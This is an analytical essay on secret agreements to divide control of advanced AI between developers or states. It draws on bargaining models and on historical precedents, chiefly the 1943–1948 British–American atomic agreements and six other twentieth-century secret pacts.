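Some agreements might be impossible to reach in public. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) adds a second domestic audience to the usual model, so that the leader who receives a threat can also be punished for giving in. A private threat is less believable than a public one, but giving in to it is less humiliating, and Kurizaki shows that it can be equally effective. Suppose a government would lose 20 by defying a real threat, 15 by conceding in public and 10 by conceding in private. It would concede to a public threat that it fully believed, since 15 is less than 20. It would also concede to a private threat that it thought 70% likely to be real, since its expected loss from defiance would be 14 (70% of 20), which is more than 10. Conceding in private would leave it 5 better off than conceding in public.

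Kurizaki's historical example is the dispute over the Alaska-Canada border. The secret part of the 1962 missile bargain between Kennedy and Khrushchev is a better-known case of a concession that was easier to make in private. A US president who publicly offered China a veto over an American AI system, even in return for the same veto over a Chinese one, would face attacks at home that could end the negotiation before anyone had weighed its merits. A chief executive who made a rival company the same offer would have to explain it to investors who had paid for a chance to win outright.

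Private talks also do less lasting damage when they fail. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) models two groups that meet repeatedly and unreliably remember their last encounter. Some groups always choose conflict, while others prefer peace if they feel safe enough, and one side can send the other a private reassurance at some sacrifice to itself. These messages make conflict between two peaceful groups less likely to start, but do not shorten it once it has begun. If there is even a small chance of a leak, a leaked success can lead to permanent peace and a leaked failure to permanent distrust, because every later generation knows about it. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer public pledges where the public would respond to one success with lasting forgiveness, and private channels where it would not.

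Publishing an agreement could also reveal where each side keeps its model weights, who guards them, and how close each is to AGI. This would help thieves and hostile governments, and rivals who learned that two leading developers had joined forces might speed up their own work. The security argument is strong for inspection reports and technical annexes, but weaker for the promise itself. A promise such as "Whoever builds AGI first will give the other a veto" would not help anyone steal a model. Publishing the promise could still alarm rivals, but they might find out anyway and be more alarmed by the concealment. Neither argument answers the democratic objection that people should have a say in who controls something so powerful.

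### Exposure as a bond between the parties

Secrecy also gives each signatory something to use against the other. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, uses this to explain why enemies sometimes believe private assurances that take no effort to give. A leader who faces strong opposition at home takes a risk by secretly reassuring an enemy, because the enemy could reveal the assurance and the leader's opponents could attack the leader for it. The enemy can infer from this risk that the leader is probably sincere. Her cases are Richard Nixon's secret assurances to Chinese leaders in 1972 and the secret talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the first Oslo agreement in 1993.

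Secrecy therefore has two opposite effects on the cost of breaking a promise. Let $R$ be what the betrayed party can do to the winner without anyone's help, such as refusing to work with it again. Let $A$ be the penalty outsiders would impose for breaking a public promise, $E$ the damage to the winner if the secret came out, and $x$ the amount by which breaking the promise raises the chance of that happening. Then

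$$C_{\text{public}}=R+A, \qquad C_{\text{secret}}=R+xE.$$

Only the increase in the chance of exposure counts, since a leak that would happen whether or not the winner keeps its word gives it no reason to do so. A secret promise is more binding than a public one if $xE$ is greater than $A$.

In the earlier case, the prize is 100 and $C$ is 10. Suppose the rival accounts for 4 of that 10 and outsiders for 6. If the letter is secret and could never come out, $C$ falls to 4, and so does the largest transfer the winner can credibly promise. Now suppose that breaking the promise raises the chance of exposure from 10% to 70%, and that the winner would lose 15 if exposed. This adds 9 (60% of 15) to $C$, which becomes 13, so the secret letter is more binding than the public one. But if the winner is so powerful after the transition that it would lose only 5 from exposure, $C$ is 7, which is less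 than the public letter's 10.

This bond is probably strongest before the transition, when both companies still depend on regulators, investors and staff. But publishing the letter then would also hurt the company that published it, so each might doubt that the other would do it. Once the race is over, the losing company has less to protect, so its threat to publish is more believable, but the winner has less reason to fear it. Nixon still faced an election in the year he gave his assurances, whereas a company or government with far more powerful AI than anyone else might not depend on its audience in the same way.

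The leverage may also be uneven. A letter dividing control of AGI between two companies would badly damage a chief executive who has publicly promised that AGI will belong to everyone, but it might do little harm to a rival who never made that promise. If the agreement is between states, a government that censors its press could keep a leak from its own citizens. Takei and colleagues' respondents expected dictators to be punished as much as elected leaders, but they were judging a threat that the public had heard.

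Exposure is also a clumsy way to enforce a promise. It works only once, and a loser that can ruin the winner by publishing the letter might demand more than it was promised. A winner that expected this might see less reason to keep its word.

### When outsiders suspect a pact

A hidden agreement can cause trouble even if outsiders do not suspect it exists. The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied secret alliances as a cause of war. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* summarizes their argument that bargaining can fail when a state is secretly stronger than its opponent expects. Developers who disagree about the odds can fail to renegotiate for the same reason. A third developer that did not know its two rivals had pooled their chips would overrate its own chance of winning, and might hold out for more than they would offer.

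If outsiders do suspect something, the pact need not even exist to affect them. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, two peaceful groups get 1 each if both hold back and 0 if both choose conflict. A group that attacks while the other holds back gets $g$, which is less than 1, and the group that held back loses $\ell$. The same payoffs can describe a developer deciding whether to race. If it expects the others to hold back unless they have a secret pact, and $h$ is the probability it gives to such a pact, it will race when

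$$h>\frac{1-g}{1+\ell-g}.$$

If $g$ is 0.5 and $\ell$ is 1, the developer races only if its suspicion exceeds one in three. If the loss from being left behind is 9 instead of 1, a suspicion of just over 5% is enough to make it race. In the earlier illustration, an outsider who had heard nothing put the chance of a hard-to-detect secret letter at about 8%. With the larger loss, that outsider would race even if nobody had signed anything. The others might then see it speeding up and do the same, which would seem to confirm its suspicion.

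In the pooling example, the third developer lost 1 if it guessed wrong in either direction, so it could safely ignore a weak rumor. But in a race for AGI, wrongly trusting rivals could be much worse than wrongly distrusting them. An outsider could also hedge by stockpiling chips, demanding access to its suppliers' models or making its own secret pact. A legislature could impose strict rules on companies that had done nothing wrong.

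Talking may help. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov describe earlier work by Baliga and Sjöström in which even messages with no direct effect on payoffs can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero, provided that players who would arm no matter what are very rare. But suspicion of a hidden side clause makes public pledges less reassuring. A developer can publish its promise to share AGI's benefits, but no published document can prove that there isn't a secret one. The developer could also publicly deny having private agreements about control. This would raise $E$, because exposure would then reveal a lie as well as a pact, and it might deter the developer from signing a new pact. If it has already signed one, the denial gives its partner more leverage over it.

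*Costly Concealment* (2022) offers a more hopeful argument. Acting cooperative while secretly planning something hostile is a burden for a state, so cooperative behavior is some evidence of good intentions. This should reassure outsiders most about agreements that are hard to hide, such as a joint training project with thousands of staff and its own data centers. Two chief executives can hide a letter with almost no effort, so their friendly public behavior is weak evidence about whether they have signed one.

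## Archives: the British–American atomic agreements of 1943 to 1948

In August 1943, nearly two years before the first atomic explosion, President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed a secret agreement on who would control the atomic bomb. It gave each country a veto over the other's use of the bomb, much like the veto in the imaginary letter. They hid the agreement from Congress, Parliament and most of their own ministers. By the start of 1947 American law prohibited the sharing they had promised, and a year later Britain gave up its veto. This is the closest known precedent for a secret agreement on the control of advanced AI, and enough of the archives are now open to trace how it failed.

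### How Britain became the junior partner

In the summer of 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic research, and a committee of its scientists had just concluded that an atomic bomb was practical. In October Roosevelt proposed that the two countries work on it together. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the British were unenthusiastic because they felt ahead in the science and did not face up to the economics. Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, had also warned him against leaving the work to the Americans. Cherwell wrote that however much he trusted his neighbor, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy." He was describing the commitment problem two years before Churchill signed the first of the agreements.

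By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, was warning Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset." Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in June to share everything but did not write it down. Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, notes that the lack of a written record allowed the American officials running the project to be ignorant of the policy, or pretend to be. Once the Americans overtook the British, they began to withhold information. Britain retaliated by no longer sending scientists, and the Americans then cut off all exchange.

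British officials estimated that a plutonium reactor would take up to five years to build without American help, and that a national project would need about 20,000 workers. They decided to seek American cooperation again before committing to one. The Americans still wanted help from a few British scientists, and Churchill kept pressing Roosevelt in person. This led to the Quebec Agreement of August 19, 1943.

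The two developers in the imaginary letter do not know which of them will win, whereas in Quebec both sides knew that the United States was far ahead. Britain therefore bargained from weakness. It had earlier passed up a partnership that it could probably have had on equal terms.

### What the two leaders promised

Churchill read the main terms to the House of Commons in April 1954, and they appear in Hansard (1954), the record of its debates. Arneson quotes the clauses on information in a State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

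- Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to third parties without the other's consent.
- The US president would decide what share Britain got of any industrial or commercial advantages after the war.
- The two countries would exchange scientific research fully, but would share the design and operation of large plants only as far as they needed to in order to finish the bomb quickly. A Combined Policy Committee, with American, British and Canadian members, would settle the details.

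Britain therefore had a veto over deployment but had given up any firm claim to the profits. It had also accepted restricted access to knowledge of how to build and run the plants, which was what it would most need to make its own bomb.

The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) had no end date. Churchill argued in 1954 that its first clause showed it was meant to outlast the war, since wartime allies had little need to promise not to bomb each other. But the agreement begins by citing "our common safety in the present War," which could equally suggest a wartime arrangement.

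The leaders dealt with the postwar period more directly in September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They initialed an aide-mémoire, a short note of what they had agreed in conversation. They promised in it that "full collaboration" on atomic energy for military and commercial purposes would continue after the defeat of Japan until both governments agreed to end it.

This note almost certainly dates from September 19, though some sources date it to September 18. The typed heading and a handwritten date on the copy in Roosevelt's papers both give September 18. But on the British copy, which the State Department printed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill's secretary, John Martin, wrote "actually 19th" in the margin. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the visit supports Martin, citing a memoir by Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's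 chief of staff, that lists the atomic discussion after a lunch on September 19.

### Bohr's proposal and the promise to France

The Hyde Park note also rejected any move to tell the world about the bomb with a view to international control. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged both leaders to disclose the bomb before it could damage relations after the war. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but Churchill was hostile. The note's third clause, printed in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

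Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, had similar worries. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* describes his warning that a British–American monopoly would push the Soviet Union into an extraordinary effort to build its own bomb. Bush and his colleague James Conant thought the Soviets could succeed in as little as three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected it to take them twenty, but they tested a bomb in 1949.

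The agreement was secret, but the Soviet spy Ursula Kuczynski reported details of it to Moscow on September 4, 1943, 16 days after the leaders signed it. Bohr was right that the monopoly would not last, but it is less clear that openness would have prevented an arms race. The Soviet Union resisted the plan for international control that the United States put to the United Nations in 1946.

Britain had meanwhile secretly promised to share nuclear information with France after the war, in return for free use of important patents on nuclear reactors. The patents were held by Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, with which the physicist Hans von Halban had worked before he left France for Britain. When the Americans found out about the promise in 1944, they and the Canadians objected that it broke the Quebec clause on third parties. Britain could not keep both promises, so it broke the one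 to France. Anderson and the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, wanted to offer the French a place in the project later, but Churchill refused.

An AI developer could get into the same difficulty by making separate secret promises to a rival, an investor and a government. None of the three could check in advance whether the promises conflicted. Britain's choice suggests that, if they did, the developer would keep its promise to the partner it needed most.

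### The one time Britain used its consent

In the summer of 1945 the Americans kept their promise to Britain by asking for its consent to use the bomb against Japan. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes how Churchill initialed his approval on July 1 and a British field marshal passed it to the Combined Policy Committee on July 4. Because Britain agreed, nobody found out what the Americans would have done if it had refused. The official British historians of the period thought their country was too weak to do anything but approve.

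Hymans adds that Churchill had made sure he would hear few objections. He repeatedly refused to brief the full Cabinet or the military chiefs, and wrote "What can they do about it?" beside one request from Anderson. Yet Anderson, Cherwell and the British ambassador in Washington, Lord Halifax, all had reservations about using the bomb without more diplomacy first. Because of the secrecy, Churchill alone controlled in practice the veto that the agreement gave Britain.

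Even the War Cabinet did not know what Churchill had signed. According to Hansard, when he was questioned in Parliament in 1954, he accepted that ministers had heard only that there was some agreement. He said the matter had been too secret to reveal to Parliament, so the question of ratifying it never arose.

### Two new leaders and a vague phrase

Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945. His successor, Harry Truman, knew nothing of the Hyde Park note, and American officials could not find their copy. Someone had apparently misfiled it with naval papers, thinking that "Tube Alloys," the British code name for the project, had to do with guns or boiler tubes. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of the note. Groves doubted that it was genuine until the American copy turned up years later.

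The Department of Energy's history states that Roosevelt showed the note to none of his advisers. This slightly exaggerates, because Martin recorded giving Leahy a copy to pass to Cherwell. But no one who knew about the note could hold the new president to it. Churchill lost power in July, and his successor, Clement Attlee, later said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the bomb. Both signatories had therefore left office before the United States bombed Hiroshima.

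Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, met in Washington that November. On November 15 they declared publicly that they were not convinced that spreading practical atomic information would help before there were enforceable safeguards (Truman Library, 1945). The next day they signed a secret memorandum saying they wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" among themselves. A longer paper, signed by Groves and Anderson, limited that cooperation to basic scientific research. It would also have replaced British consent to the use of the bomb with prior consultation.

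Britain soon announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and wanted American help. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime projects so that the work could be done in America, and was now entitled to the results. Truman replied on April 20, 1946. In his memoirs, serialized in a New Zealand newspaper (Papers Past, *Control of Atomic Weapons*), he quotes his argument that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged the United States to help build a British plant after the war. Arneson records that Truman also said "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and that when he signed, nobody had told him it meant more.

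Attlee asked King to support his reading of the phrase. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (Acheson, 1946) reports that King declined. The Canadian embassy replied only that Canada had given the Americans full information about its own work, and Acheson saw this reply as a way to avoid interpreting the phrase. The three countries had named no arbiter, and Canada, the only other party present at the talks, would not act as one.

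Truman had a reasonable case under the Quebec Agreement, which restricted information about plants, and the Groves–Anderson paper also supported his case. But the memorandum he had signed contained no such limit. The Hyde Park note favored Britain even more because it promised full collaboration for military purposes and neither side could end it alone. However, Truman had not known about the note, and his officials could not find it.

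### A law passed in ignorance

The Combined Policy Committee tried to write a new agreement, but the American members worried that Article 102 of the United Nations Charter would require them to register it, and that publicity would damage the UN talks on international control. In April 1946 the British suggested recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead. The Americans replied that they would have to report this too, because it changed the basis of the cooperation.

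Less than two years later, the United States accepted an arrangement in exactly this form, as a secret minute of the committee. By then it had given up on the UN talks, so it had less reason to fear publicity, and it wanted something from Britain. The legal objection may have been sincere in 1946, but it did not stop the United States from making a deal when it wanted one.

Congress, meanwhile, was writing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. Brown notes that the bill originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and the section titled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information." Truman signed the law on August 1. It covered civilian as well as military information and made some disclosures punishable by death. When it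 took effect at the start of 1947, British scientists could no longer see papers they had written days earlier.

The legislators did not know about the Quebec Agreement or the Hyde Park note. Truman knew about the Quebec Agreement and had cited it to Attlee more than three months before he signed the Act. Roosevelt's death therefore does not fully explain the failure. The executive branch knew of a promise that Congress was about to make illegal and did not tell Congress.

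It still had not done so in February 1947, when the Combined Policy Committee met again. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) record Acheson saying that, if it became necessary to tell congressional committees, the United States would try to warn its partners first so that they could inform their parliaments at the same time. Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy, attended the meeting and signed the minutes on behalf of a British secretary.

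On May 12, 1947, almost four years after the Quebec Agreement was signed, officials gave an oral summary of the agreements to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the new congressional body overseeing the program. They left out the November 1945 memorandum. Committee members were furious that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb and pressed Truman to end the veto. They also learned that half the uranium from the Belgian Congo was going to Britain while the American program was running short.

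### The uranium bargain of 1948

That uranium gave Britain the leverage that written promises had not. In December 1945, Groves (1945) estimated in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* that the partners controlled 97% of uranium output from the countries then producing it. During the war, all the Congo ore had gone to the United States. In July 1946 the two governments agreed to split new ore equally, and Britain, which had no large reactors running yet, built up a stockpile of about 3,200 tons.

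Negotiations reopened in late 1947. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the Joint Committee that the British had arrived with instructions not to give up a single pound of their stockpile. They gave way after the Americans argued that no Western country would be safe if the US bomb program slowed down. The talks produced a modus vivendi, or temporary working arrangement, on January 7, 1948. The United States would get all the Congo's production for two years and most of Britain's stockpile, and the Quebec Agreement ended, including its veto.

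In return, Britain got technical information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed. The arrangement also left out the clause on industrial and commercial gains, according to a 1950 briefing described by the Churchill Archives Centre (1950). Lovett assured the committee that the United States would learn more than it gave. He had reason to stress the deal's benefits, because the politicians he was addressing had demanded better terms. But Arneson later confirmed that the Americans shared less than Britain wanted.

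Lovett also contrasted the new arrangement with the "mysterious under-cover arrangements" of the war, but it too was top secret. His legal advisers had told him that a modus vivendi did not need the Senate's approval, and he wrote in his notes that he hoped he would not have to give each member a copy. A few members of Congress now knew about the agreement, but the public did not.

A small group of ministers had already decided in secret in January 1947, without the main economic ministers, that Britain would make its own bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952. In the meantime, it had lost its say over American atomic weapons just as the United States began stationing bombers in Britain, in 1948, that might one day carry them. There was no explicit agreement on their use. When Attlee went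 to Washington during the Korean War, Truman was ready to promise him that the United States would seek British consent, but Acheson dissuaded Truman.

### Why the promises failed

The change in relative power best explains the timing. The United States first stopped sharing in 1942, while Roosevelt and Churchill were both in office and before anyone had exposed a major atomic spy. By then, the Americans no longer needed much help. They resumed the exchange in 1943, when British scientists could again be useful, and restored full nuclear cooperation in 1958, after Britain had its own weapons and the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed Washington. Kimball considers the McMahon Act more a symptom than a cause of the rift after the war.

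The imbalance of power does not fully explain why the United States stopped collaborating, since it was even further ahead in 1944, when Roosevelt promised to continue. He might have tried to keep that promise, but Truman took over just as the war was ending, so it is hard to separate the effect of a new president from that of a reduced need for British scientists. The change of presidents did at least remove the one American with a personal stake in the deal.

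The 1945 wording was vague, and a clearer phrase would have made Truman's refusal more awkward, but the Hyde Park note was fairly clear and helped Britain no more. Fear of spies made the McMahon Act harsher, and American officials also worried that plants in Britain would be vulnerable in another war. These fears do not explain the break in 1942, although the exposure of the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a spy in 1950 ended hopes of a joint program.

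Churchill showed Senator McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British embassy on January 8, 1952, a date Hansard records. He later told Parliament that McMahon had replied at once that there would have been no McMahon Act if Congress had seen the agreement. McMahon had died by then, and Churchill was defending himself against the opposition. Churchill also hoped to persuade Congress to relax the Act, according to the University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January 1954*. But the remark is plausible, because McMahon had said in public that his committee knew nothing of the agreements when it wrote the law.

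It is unclear whether he was right about what Congress would have done. When the Joint Committee learned of the veto in 1947, it demanded an end to it. If Congress had known in 1946, it might have exempted Britain from the Act, or it might have ended the agreement a year or two sooner. Secrecy did deprive Britain of allies, because Attlee could protest to Truman by telegram but could not appeal to Congress or the American public without revealing the agreement. The United States broke its promise mainly because it could do so without serious harm to itself, and secrecy reduced the political damage.

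### How AI differs

Britain and the United States were close allies fighting a common enemy, and they still could not make the promise last. Rival AI developers, or the United States and China, would start with less trust. The atomic case was also easier because everyone could tell when the bomb existed, which may not be true of AGI.

Another difference is that private companies own the most advanced AI systems. The 1946 Act put reactors and production plants under government ownership and gave a federal commission control of technical information, as ICAAD describes. Two companies can sign a letter without involving a legislature, but they cannot promise that a government will respect it. A law that nationalized the leading developer, or barred it from sharing its model with foreigners, could cancel the letter much as the 1946 Act cancelled the wartime promises.

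AI is also much easier to copy than the bomb was. Brown writes that the better-informed Americans knew there was no scientific secret to the bomb, only technical and industrial barriers. Britain needed uranium, reactors and years of construction to overcome them. A developer that already had its rival's weights, or a thief who stole them, would need only enough chips. Chips are more like uranium than weights are, and a party that controlled their supply might have leverage like Britain's in 1947.

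Britain also had time to recover. Its scientists brought home much of what they had learned in America, and Britain tested its own bomb less than six years after deciding to build one. The loser of an AI race might instead fall further behind each month if the winner used its system to build better ones.

The agreement might also not have covered later technology. According to Hansard, Churchill was asked in 1954 whether the Quebec Agreement would have covered the hydrogen bomb, and he said that he would have applied it to the new weapon if it had still been in force. The Americans might have disagreed. The question never became urgent, because they did not decide to develop the hydrogen bomb until 1950, when the agreement was no longer in force. The same question could arise much sooner for an AI agreement if the first AGI helped to build its successor.

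## Historical cases and data: other secret agreements between states

The British–American promises might have failed for reasons specific to them, such as a misfiled note and a president's death, so it is useful to compare them with six other secret agreements from the twentieth century. None of the six divided control of a technology that did not exist yet, although three concerned nuclear weapons.

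| Agreement | Promise | Who did not know | How long it held | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of London, 1915 | Territory for Italy if it joined the war | Italy's parliament, Serbia | Italy kept its side at once; its allies kept theirs only in part, in 1919 | The Bolsheviks published it from Russian files in 1917 |
| Sykes–Picot, 1916 | Britain and France would divide the Ottoman Empire's Arab lands | Britain's Arab allies | Two and a half years, until Britain got better terms | The Bolsheviks published it in 1917 |
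| German–Soviet secret protocol, 1939 | The two would divide eastern Europe | The countries they divided | 22 months | Captured German files, 1946–48 |
| Missiles in Turkey, 1962 | The United States would remove them | Turkey, Congress, some of Kennedy's own advisers | The United States carried it out in six months | Former officials admitted it in the 1980s |
| US–Japan understandings, 1960 and 1969 | Ships with nuclear weapons could visit Japanese ports; the weapons could return to Okinawa in an emergency | Japan's parliament and voters | Port visits until 1991; the Okinawa promise never faced a test | Retired officials from 1981, an official inquiry in 2010 |
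| US–Israeli understanding, 1969 | Israel would keep its nuclear weapons hidden and Washington would stop objecting | Congress, most American officials | Apparently more than 50 years | Historians pieced it together from declassified memos |

### Quick exchanges and distant promises

The bargain over American missiles in Turkey went most smoothly. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months if the Soviets kept the promise secret. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba first and had to trust the Americans to follow. He tried to get the promise in writing, but Robert Kennedy handed back his letter. The last American missiles left Turkey in April 1963.

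This was an easy promise to keep. The missiles were nearly obsolete and submarines could do their job, so the United States had little to gain by holding on to them. The United States also fulfilled the promise quickly, so Lyndon Johnson inherited no secret obligation when he became president that November. This mattered because Kennedy had apparently never told him about the deal.

Italy did worse from its 1915 agreement because it had to carry out its side first. In a secret treaty, Britain, France and Russia promised it a list of territories if it joined the war on their side within a month. Italy was still formally allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, and most of its parliament wanted to stay neutral. It declared war on Austria-Hungary in May and lost roughly half a million soldiers. At the peace conference in 1919 it had little left to bargain with. President Woodrow Wilson, whose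 country had not signed the treaty, refused to let Italy have the stretch of Dalmatian coast that its allies had promised. Britain and France said they would honor the treaty but did not insist on it. Italy did get Trieste and the South Tyrol.

Britain and France drew up the Sykes–Picot zones while British officials were encouraging Sharif Hussein of Mecca to expect an independent Arab state. By the end of the war, British troops occupied most of the region. Prime Minister David Lloyd George then asked his French counterpart, Georges Clemenceau, for Mosul, which was in the French zone, and for Palestine, which the two countries had meant to put under international administration. Clemenceau agreed in a private talk in December 1918 that neither side officially recorded. He wanted British support against Germany, and France still got Syria and Lebanon. The two countries kept the agreement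 but changed the division to suit Britain, whose troops held the territory.

Within four weeks of signing the secret protocol to their public non-aggression pact, Hitler and Stalin had both invaded Poland, and in 1940 the Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states. But the bargain also required each to keep leaving the other alone after it had taken territory. Germany relied on Soviet neutrality while it was fighting France. After France fell in June 1940, Hitler needed that neutrality much less, and he expected to defeat the Soviet Union within months. He invaded in June 1941, while Soviet trains were still delivering grain to Germany.

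Carrying out an agreement quickly therefore protects it if it is an exchange, but not if it is a promise of restraint. The letter's veto is a promise of restraint, and nothing changes hands when the developers sign it.

### Promises that both sides went on needing

The two longest-lasting agreements also required restraint, and in both the partners continued to need each other. When the United States and Japan revised their security treaty in 1960, the United States publicly agreed to consult Japan before bringing nuclear weapons into the country. In his edited collection of declassified American documents, Wampler (2009) describes a secret record of discussion that limited this duty to "introducing" the weapons, meaning placing them on Japanese soil, so ships carrying them could visit without consultation. Japan wanted American nuclear protection, and the US Navy wanted Japanese ports. Each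 visit was a small matter, and if Japan had objected, the United States would have lost port access that it used constantly. The arrangement lasted until 1991, when President George H. W. Bush withdrew tactical nuclear weapons from American ships for unrelated reasons.

The United States and Japan left some questions open in 1960. In 1972 the US Navy wanted to base an aircraft carrier permanently at Yokosuka. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, thought the Japanese would see a difference between a port visit and a permanent home, and feared that a public row would force their government to demand consultation. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird replied that no consultation was necessary, and rejected basing carriers there without nuclear weapons. Neither country had named anyone to rule on such a case, so the United States interpreted the promise to consult itself, and the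 carrier *Midway* moved to Yokosuka in 1973.

The US–Israeli understanding comes closest to an agreement about who may control a powerful technology. According to the National Security Archive (2006), a Washington research institute that published the documents, American officials concluded in 1968 and 1969 that Israel was about to have a usable nuclear bomb, and several of them wanted to stop it. Burr and Cohen (2014) found that President Nixon overrode a near consensus among his senior officials about the threat. He met Prime Minister Golda Meir on September 26, 1969, and no written record of their conversation has surfaced. Later documents suggest that she promised not to test a weapon, declare it or let it become visible. The United States then stopped pressing Israel to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and ended its annual visits to the Dimona reactor.

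Each side would soon have noticed if the other had openly broken this promise, because an Israeli announcement would have been public and Israel would have felt any new American pressure immediately. A nuclear test is harder to identify. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash far off South Africa, which many analysts attribute to an Israeli nuclear test. A White House panel concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, and the understanding survived. If the analysts are right, the understanding lasted partly because the United States preferred not to find a breach. Two AI developers might likewise overlook small violations while they needed each other.

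### The people who had to carry them out

Few people knew about any of the six agreements at first, so the small number does not explain why some lasted and others failed. Telling few people helps prevent leaks, but it also leaves out people whose job is to keep the agreement.

In April 1963, the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, met Japan's foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira, and found that Ohira had no Japanese copy of the secret record. Reischauer had to take him through the English text and explain which Japanese word for "introduce" to use in public. According to Reischauer's cable, Ohira accepted the American interpretation. But Wampler leaves open whether the Japanese government had understood the deal the same way from the start.

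After that, senior Japanese civil servants passed the secret on to their successors as ministers came and went. Ryohei Murata, a former vice foreign minister, said in an interview that he had heard of the understanding from his predecessor and told the next vice minister about it. He also said that the government had been lying to its people, according to *Revealing "Secret U.S.-Japan Nuclear Understandings"*.

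In November 1969 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato negotiated Okinawa's return from American rule. The *Agreed Minute to Joint Communique* (1969), which he and Nixon signed, states that the United States would remove its nuclear weapons from the island but would require their re-entry "in time of great emergency." Sato had used a private emissary, the academic Kei Wakaizumi, who appears as "Y" in Henry Kissinger's telephone transcripts. The signed document stayed with Sato's family until his son revealed it in December 2009, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Document on secret Japan-U.S. nuclear pact kept by ex-PM Sato’s family* (2009). An official Japanese panel then judged it genuine but found that it had not bound any government after Sato's, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). If the United States had tried to invoke the agreement in, say, 1980, it might have shown Japan's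 government a document that no one there had seen, as Attlee's government did with the Hyde Park note.

American officials almost undid the Israeli understanding for the same reason. The State Department's top official for the Middle East and the ambassador to Israel both asked for a record of what Nixon had told Meir. Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote on the request that he had never seen such a record. In June 1970 an official on the Israel desk was still trying to schedule the next visit to Dimona. The White House could ignore that official because the president who had made the promise was still in office.

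Later presidents had to be told of the agreement. Adam Entous reported in *The New Yorker* in 2018 that Bill Clinton and his three successors each signed a letter that Israel took as a promise not to press it to give up its nuclear weapons. If so, Israel dealt with changes of president by asking each new one to renew the promise, at a time when it still had allies in Washington who could help it get an answer.

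### What happened after exposure

The Bolsheviks published the wartime treaties to discredit the governments that had made them. Ottoman leaders cited Sykes–Picot as proof that Britain had deceived the Arabs. British officials reassured Hussein, and the Arab revolt continued because it depended on British money and weapons. Britain and France kept their plans. Russia lost what its allies had promised it because its new government rejected the deal.

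Soviet leaders denied that the 1939 protocol existed until December 1989, more than 40 years after the United States had published the German copy. In August 1989, on the pact's fiftieth anniversary, about two million people formed a human chain across the Baltic states. Germany had broken the agreement and lost the war decades earlier, but the people whose fate it had decided still cared about it. In the Cuban case, secrecy let Americans wrongly believe for two decades that Khrushchev had withdrawn his missiles in return for only a promise not to invade Cuba.

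In Japan, the signatories seem to have overestimated the danger of disclosure. A State Department paper from the 1970s called the port visits potentially the most disruptive issue between the two countries. Reischauer described the arrangement to a Japanese newspaper in May 1981. The government denied it, and the ruling Liberal Democratic Party stayed in power for another 12 years. The official panel confirmed the pacts in March 2010 and found previous governments "dishonest," according to The Japan Times' *Secret pacts existed; denials 'dishonest'*. By then the ships had not carried nuclear weapons for almost two decades and the party had already lost an election, so the alliance was hardly affected. The panel could not find many of the key documents, and Kyodo News' *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov’t policy shift* (2010) mentions a media report that the ministry had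 ordered staff to dispose of some of them.

In the six cases, exposure alone never ended an agreement that the parties still wanted. This suggests that $E$, the damage to a party if its secret comes out, may often be small, which would make exposure a weak way to enforce a secret promise. But Japan's government survived Reischauer's interview partly because Washington did not back him up. Ryall's *Ex-US president Nixon and Japan agreed to deny existence of secret deal* reports that Nixon and Sato had agreed in advance to deny their deal. A betrayed partner that published the signed text would do more harm than a retired ambassador's interview, and none of the six agreements came out that way.

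### How many alliances were secret

Political scientists have tried to count such agreements. The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) project covers military alliances signed between 1815 and 2018 and records whether each was public, partly secret or wholly secret. Raymond Kuo's *Secrecy among Friends* (2020) found that more than 80% of alliance ties were wholly or partly secret between 1870 and 1916. Secret pacts were rare at other times since 1815. Kuo's later book, *Following the Leader*, finds that secrecy declined steeply after the First World War and that secret pacts have since made up a negligible, and at times nonexistent, share of the world's alliances.

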